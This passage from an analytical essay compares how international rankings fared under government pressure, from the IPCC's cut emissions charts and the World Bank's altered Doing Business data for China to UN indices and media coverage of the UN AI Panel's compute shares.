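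Ottmar Edenhofer, who co-chaired the group behind the report, took a position between the two. According to *IPCC Co-Chair calls for re-thinking of policy assessments* (2014), a statement from PIK, the Potsdam climate institute where he worked, he denied that governments had turned the document into a summary *by* policymakers. With Jan Minx, he compared scientists to mapmakers and policymakers to navigators. The comparison fits country groups badly, because someone has to choose the groups before drawing the map, and that choice affects which policy options look fair.

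*Science* printed one of the deleted charts, so the figures did not stay secret. The approved summary of the IPCC's next report on limiting climate change, in 2022, divided emissions among ten regions, such as "Eastern Asia" and "North America". Grouping countries by region makes it harder to see which ones are rich enough to owe more.

Governments could also have cut the UN Panel's compute figures if they had had to approve them. A country with 75%, or even 15%, of the compute in the largest known clusters might expect other countries to ask it to pay for their access. Good data would have done little to prevent this, because the IPCC's figures were cut from the summary even though they were good enough to stay in the full report.

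### How China kept 78th place

The World Bank's *Doing Business* ranked countries each year by how easy their rules made it to run a company, and governments had no vote on it. Bank staff asked local experts about a hypothetical firm that followed every rule, then turned the answers into scores. The last edition covered 190 economies and ranked the United States sixth, just behind South Korea, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The World Bank’s Doing Business Report* (2021).

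Few publications by an international body have had as much influence as the World Bank's Doing Business ranking, which was meant to make governments compete. The Center for Global Development's *The Data Manipulation Scandal* recounts that Rwanda's president set up a unit to raise the country's score and that Narendra Modi campaigned for re-election on India's rise. The Bank boasted of 3,800 reforms related to the ranking, and used the index as a condition or a measure of success for $15 billion in loans.

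China ranked 78th in the World Bank's *Doing Business 2017*. Senior Chinese officials told the Bank's president, Jim Yong Kim, that the ranking did not reflect the country's reforms. At the time, the Bank was asking its member governments, including China, for more capital. *Investigation of Data Irregularities in Doing Business 2018 and Doing Business 2020* (Machen, Jones and colleagues, 2021) reconstructs what happened next. The Bank had hired the law firm WilmerHale to carry out the investigation.

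On 16 October 2017, the team approved a final version of the next edition with China in 85th place. China's score had improved, but less than the scores of countries ranked near it. Over the next three days, managers and staff considered several ways to raise China's rank.

| Change considered | Effect | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Add Hong Kong's data to China's | China rises to 70th | Rejected for political reasons |
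| Add Macau's data as well | Unknown | Impossible, because the team had no data for Macau |
| Use the better of Beijing and Shanghai, not an average of both | China rises, but so do similar countries | Rejected |
| Revise three data points for China alone | China rises from 85th to 78th | Adopted |

The three data points concerned starting a business, legal rights in borrowing, and paying taxes. A small group of team leaders looked for items they could reasonably question and change with the least damage to other data. For example, they gave China more credit for a law on secured loans. Experts disagreed about the law's effect, and the change did not affect any other country's score because no other country had a similar law.

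Together the changes raised China's score by nearly one point and its rank by seven places. When scores are this close, one defensible judgement can decide which country ranks higher. A ranking of countries with one or two notable AI models each would have the same weakness.

Machen and colleagues found that Kim's aides and Kristalina Georgieva, then the Bank's chief executive, had pressured the team. The lawyers did not accuse any Chinese official of misconduct, and noted that governments often took a legitimate interest in their ranks. Devex's *World Bank scraps Doing Business rankings due to data irregularities* quotes Georgieva as disagreeing "fundamentally" with the findings about her role. Shanta Devarajan, the senior director who oversaw the work, also disputed the lawyers' account and said Georgieva had asked him to verify China's numbers without compromising the ranking's integrity.

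It is unclear from the denials who ordered the changes, but there is strong evidence that they were improper. A review by the Bank's economics department had already concluded that the methodology did not justify them. Nine of the 15 team members interviewed by the Bank's internal auditors reported direct or indirect pressure to manipulate data.

The data changes also affected countries other than China. In the 2020 edition, staff changed data so that Saudi Arabia overtook Jordan as the most improved country, and other changes lowered Azerbaijan's score by nearly two points. The Bank was also selling advice to countries it ranked, including Saudi Arabia, and some of the advice Saudi Arabia paid for was on subjects that the ranking covered.

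The World Bank (2021) ended the ranking on 16 September 2021, one day after the date on the lawyers' report. Machen and colleagues had recommended reforms, including outside audits, publishing the underlying data, and a ban on sharing ranks outside the team before the ranking report was final. The Congressional Research Service asked why the Bank had cancelled the ranking instead of adopting the reforms. The Bank's replacement, *Business Ready*, first appeared in 2024 and scores economies in separate areas without ranking them overall.

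By then Georgieva was head of the International Monetary Fund, and its board had to decide whether to keep her. The change of seven places in the ranking, made four years earlier, divided the Fund's largest members. The United States and Japan reportedly favoured removing her, while China, Russia and several European governments supported her. The board kept her, saying that its review did not "conclusively demonstrate" an improper role.

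### Rankings that have lasted

The UN Development Programme has published its Human Development Index since 1990. The index combines three scores between 0 and 1, for health, education and income:

HDI = (health × education × income)^(1/3).

Life expectancy determines the health score, years of schooling the education score, and national income per person the income score. The 2025 edition ranked the United States 17th and China 78th out of 193 countries and territories.

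China ranked the same in this index as in the edition of *Doing Business* that staff altered, but the index caused no comparable scandal. One reason may be that a Chinese official who disliked the result could see what produced it. China's education score is the lowest of its three scores, partly because its adults average only about eight years of schooling. The Programme also takes its figures from other agencies, which rely largely on national statistics, so it has few judgements of its own to revise.

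China may also mind a low rank less in this index. It describes itself as a developing country in trade and climate talks, and ranking 78th is consistent with that. In *Doing Business*, the same rank implied that its reforms had not gone far enough.

UN Trade and Development (UNCTAD) publishes a ranking closer to AI, the frontier technologies readiness index, which scores countries on internet infrastructure, skills, research, industry and access to finance. In 2025 the United States ranked first and China 21st out of 170 countries. China is second by notable models and by compute in the largest known clusters, so the index clearly measures something different from these two measures. Several of its indicators are rates or averages, such as the proportion of people online, which do not rise just because a country is large.

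In 1991 the UN Development Programme published a Human Freedom Index, which scored 88 countries on political and civil rights. Many developing countries protested, and the Programme soon dropped it. Governments had no more power over its text than over that of the Human Development Index, which the Programme also published. The difference was that the freedom scores relied on an outside writer's judgements about how governments treated their citizens.

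Chinese researchers also rank countries. Yi Zeng, China's nominee to the Safety Report's Expert Advisory Panel, leads the group behind the AI Governance International Evaluation Index (AGILE). Its 2025 edition scored 40 countries on 43 indicators. The index covers how countries develop and govern AI, so a high score does not mean that a country has the best models. Still, it is evidence that Chinese experts would not object to every ranking of countries by AI performance.

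The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI lists AGILE among the references of its *Preliminary Report*. It also cites the UNCTAD report that contains the readiness index, but it does so for the number of countries that lack a national AI strategy or take no part in governance talks. It cites the OECD's new AI index when describing national AI capacity. The panel therefore relies on sources that score countries, and it could have reproduced UNCTAD's ranking with a sentence of explanation.

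### What separates the cases

These cases allow a rough comparison, but they cannot prove a general rule because there are few of them and the failures are better known than the successes.

| Comparison | Who settled the text | What depended on it | How governments could object | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IPCC figures, 2014 | Governments, by consensus | Positions in the coming Paris talks | At the approval meeting | Cut from the summary, kept in the full report |
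| *Doing Business* | World Bank staff and managers | Reforms, investment, some loans | In private, to the Bank's leaders | Data changed, ranking ended |
| Human Freedom Index, 1991 | UN Development Programme | Reputation for respecting rights | By protesting afterwards | Dropped |
| Human Development Index | UN Development Programme | Mainly reputation | By correcting the statistics at their source | Published since 1990 |
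| UNCTAD readiness index | UNCTAD staff | Mainly reputation | By correcting the statistics at their source | Still published |

Keeping governments out of the approval process would have saved the IPCC's figures, but it does not always prevent pressure. No government approved the World Bank's *Doing Business*, and pressure still reached the staff through their own managers. The IPCC's procedure at least made the objections visible. The delegates removed accurate figures but did not replace them with false ones, and the originals stayed in the full report. Readers of *Doing Business* could not know that China's place had changed two weeks before publication.

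Governments seem more likely to object to a comparison when more depends on it. The IPCC's figures and China's rank both became a problem when the governments concerned were negotiating over something valuable. The Human Development Index is not usually tied to such a negotiation. This does not explain why governments opposed the Human Freedom Index, which had little to do with money or a treaty.

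How governments can challenge the data also matters. A government that disputes its life expectancy figure has to produce a better estimate, which other countries' statisticians can check. For *Doing Business*, Bank staff discussed the experts' answers with input from country representatives, according to the Center for Global Development, and outsiders never saw the individual answers. A government could therefore ask for sympathetic treatment without offering new evidence.

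A change in method can shift a country's rank and cause a dispute even if nobody intends to favour a country. In January 2018 the World Bank's chief economist, Paul Romer, apologised to Chile because he believed new methods, rather than new policies, had caused wide swings in its rank. He also suggested that the rankings had been deliberately manipulated, but later withdrew that suggestion and resigned within two weeks of making it. An AI ranking would face changes in method constantly, because researchers have to replace tests as models master them.

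By these standards, a table of notable models or known compute resembles the UN indices that have lasted. The sources and counting rules are public, and a government that found an error could point to the missing model or cluster. An estimate of how many months China is behind is more like *Doing Business*, because it depends so much on who chooses the tests. Whether to include Hong Kong in China's total could also come up, since Stanford's index counts Hong Kong's models separately.

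Hidden changes would be harder to make at the UN Panel than at the World Bank. All 40 members can read every draft, and the Panel sells no advice and collects none of the test scores itself. Someone could still choose among published estimates to please a government. To guard against this, the members could decide which tests and sources to use before seeing the results, and publish every estimate that met their criteria.

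More will also depend on the Panel's text in 2027, when governments may decide the Panel's future and are due to negotiate at the second Global Dialogue. The IPCC's figures became unacceptable in this kind of situation.

### What readers made of the shares

The UN Panel published shares but did not rank countries by capability. The first accounts of its *Preliminary Report* still varied considerably, which suggests that this choice did not keep the panel neutral in practice. If it had, readers in different countries should have had roughly the same picture of where AI is built.

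The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, carried a Reuters story that listed the main points. The National, from the United Arab Emirates, and The Next Web's *UN’s first global AI science panel* (2026) also covered the launch. So did two state news agencies, Xinhua in *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) and the Emirati agency WAM (2026). Fudan University in Shanghai published a longer commentary five days later.

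| Account | American figures | Chinese figures | Description of concentration |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Standard (Reuters) | 75% of compute | 15% of compute | Development is more concentrated than use |
| The National | 75% of compute | 15% of compute | The two countries' companies develop almost all leading models |
| The Next Web | About three-quarters of compute | Roughly 15% of compute | The two countries have about 90% together |
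| Fudan University | About three-quarters of compute, 59 models | None | A few companies and countries hold most of the technical capability |
| WAM | None | None | Access is concentrated in developed countries |
| Xinhua | None | None | None |

Reuters and The National reported the shares accurately. The Next Web wrote that the United States "controls" about three-quarters of the computing power behind the leading AI supercomputers, but the UN Panel had given only the location of the machines. The Next Web also described the 90% as the compute that trains the most capable systems, although many of the clusters do other work. Both changes made a figure about location sound like a measure of power over AI.

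Even so, the shares did not dominate the coverage. Reuters put them fifth in a list of nine points, after the warnings about deceptive AI and the lack of control methods. In The National, Ressa's summary of the findings included concentration but named no country. Rankings can attract a lot of attention, and those in *Doing Business* had made the front pages of major newspapers around the world. If the UN had said that China was eight months behind the United States, many outlets would probably have made that the headline, at the expense of the warnings. This is a practical reason to leave the comparison out, whatever the effect on neutrality.

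The full text of Xinhua's story gives no national shares and does not mention concentration. Haste is at least as likely a reason as censorship. Most of the story quotes or paraphrases the United Nations (2026) press release, and a reporter working from the release would not have needed to open the report. The story is timestamped 1:45 a.m. on 2 July, presumably Beijing time, which was early afternoon in New York on the day of the launch. Xinhua did include Ressa's warning that the forces driving AI forward "are not the forces that will deliver its benefits".

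WAM warned that AI could leave very few governments and companies in control of powerful systems, but it did not name the governments. It also did not mention Falcon, the Emirati model that the Panel names, so it was not simply seeking credit for the UAE. Its remark that access is concentrated in developed countries is suitable for comparing users, but it would be misleading as a description of where AI is built, because the UN usually classes China as a developing country.

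Fudan University omitted the Chinese figures, although its writers had clearly read the whole report. They noted that American models made up more than half the world total, and wrote that Qwen and DeepSeek had become an important force among open-weight models.

The writers may not have been trying to hide Chinese weakness. In a summary of Stanford's AI index, Fudan University gave both countries' counts for 2023, with 61 models for the United States and 15 for China, and wrote that the gap between the leading powers had since narrowed sharply. A count of 35 against 59 would have supported the same story. (That summary also calls the models "top-tier", which turns a count of notable models into a claim about quality.)

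A better explanation may be what the commentary asks for. It argues that compute, data, talent and money are highly concentrated in "Northern countries", which therefore have a greater responsibility to support the global South. China's 15% would complicate this argument, since it exceeds the combined 10% held by all countries other than China and the United States. A reader who knew that might ask whether China should provide support too.

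The dispute at the IPCC was about the same difficulty. The middle-income countries did not want figures that might add to their obligations. The Fudan commentary leaves out a figure that might add to China's obligations. A published share can therefore be politically awkward even without a ranking.

Shares are also easy to quote selectively, because someone can give the American figure without the Chinese one and still be accurate. This is harder to do with a statement about the gap between the two countries, which has to mention both. But if the statement gave a range, officials could still quote only the end that suited them.

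Governments had the same shares available when they met in Geneva a few days after the launch. Tanner and colleagues do not list concentration among the themes of the American speech at the Global Dialogue. Capacity-building, which governments made a priority, depends on the shares more than on any ranking, because a government seeking compute or training needs to know who can offer them. That priority also gives the countries with the largest shares a reason to prefer vaguer figures next time.
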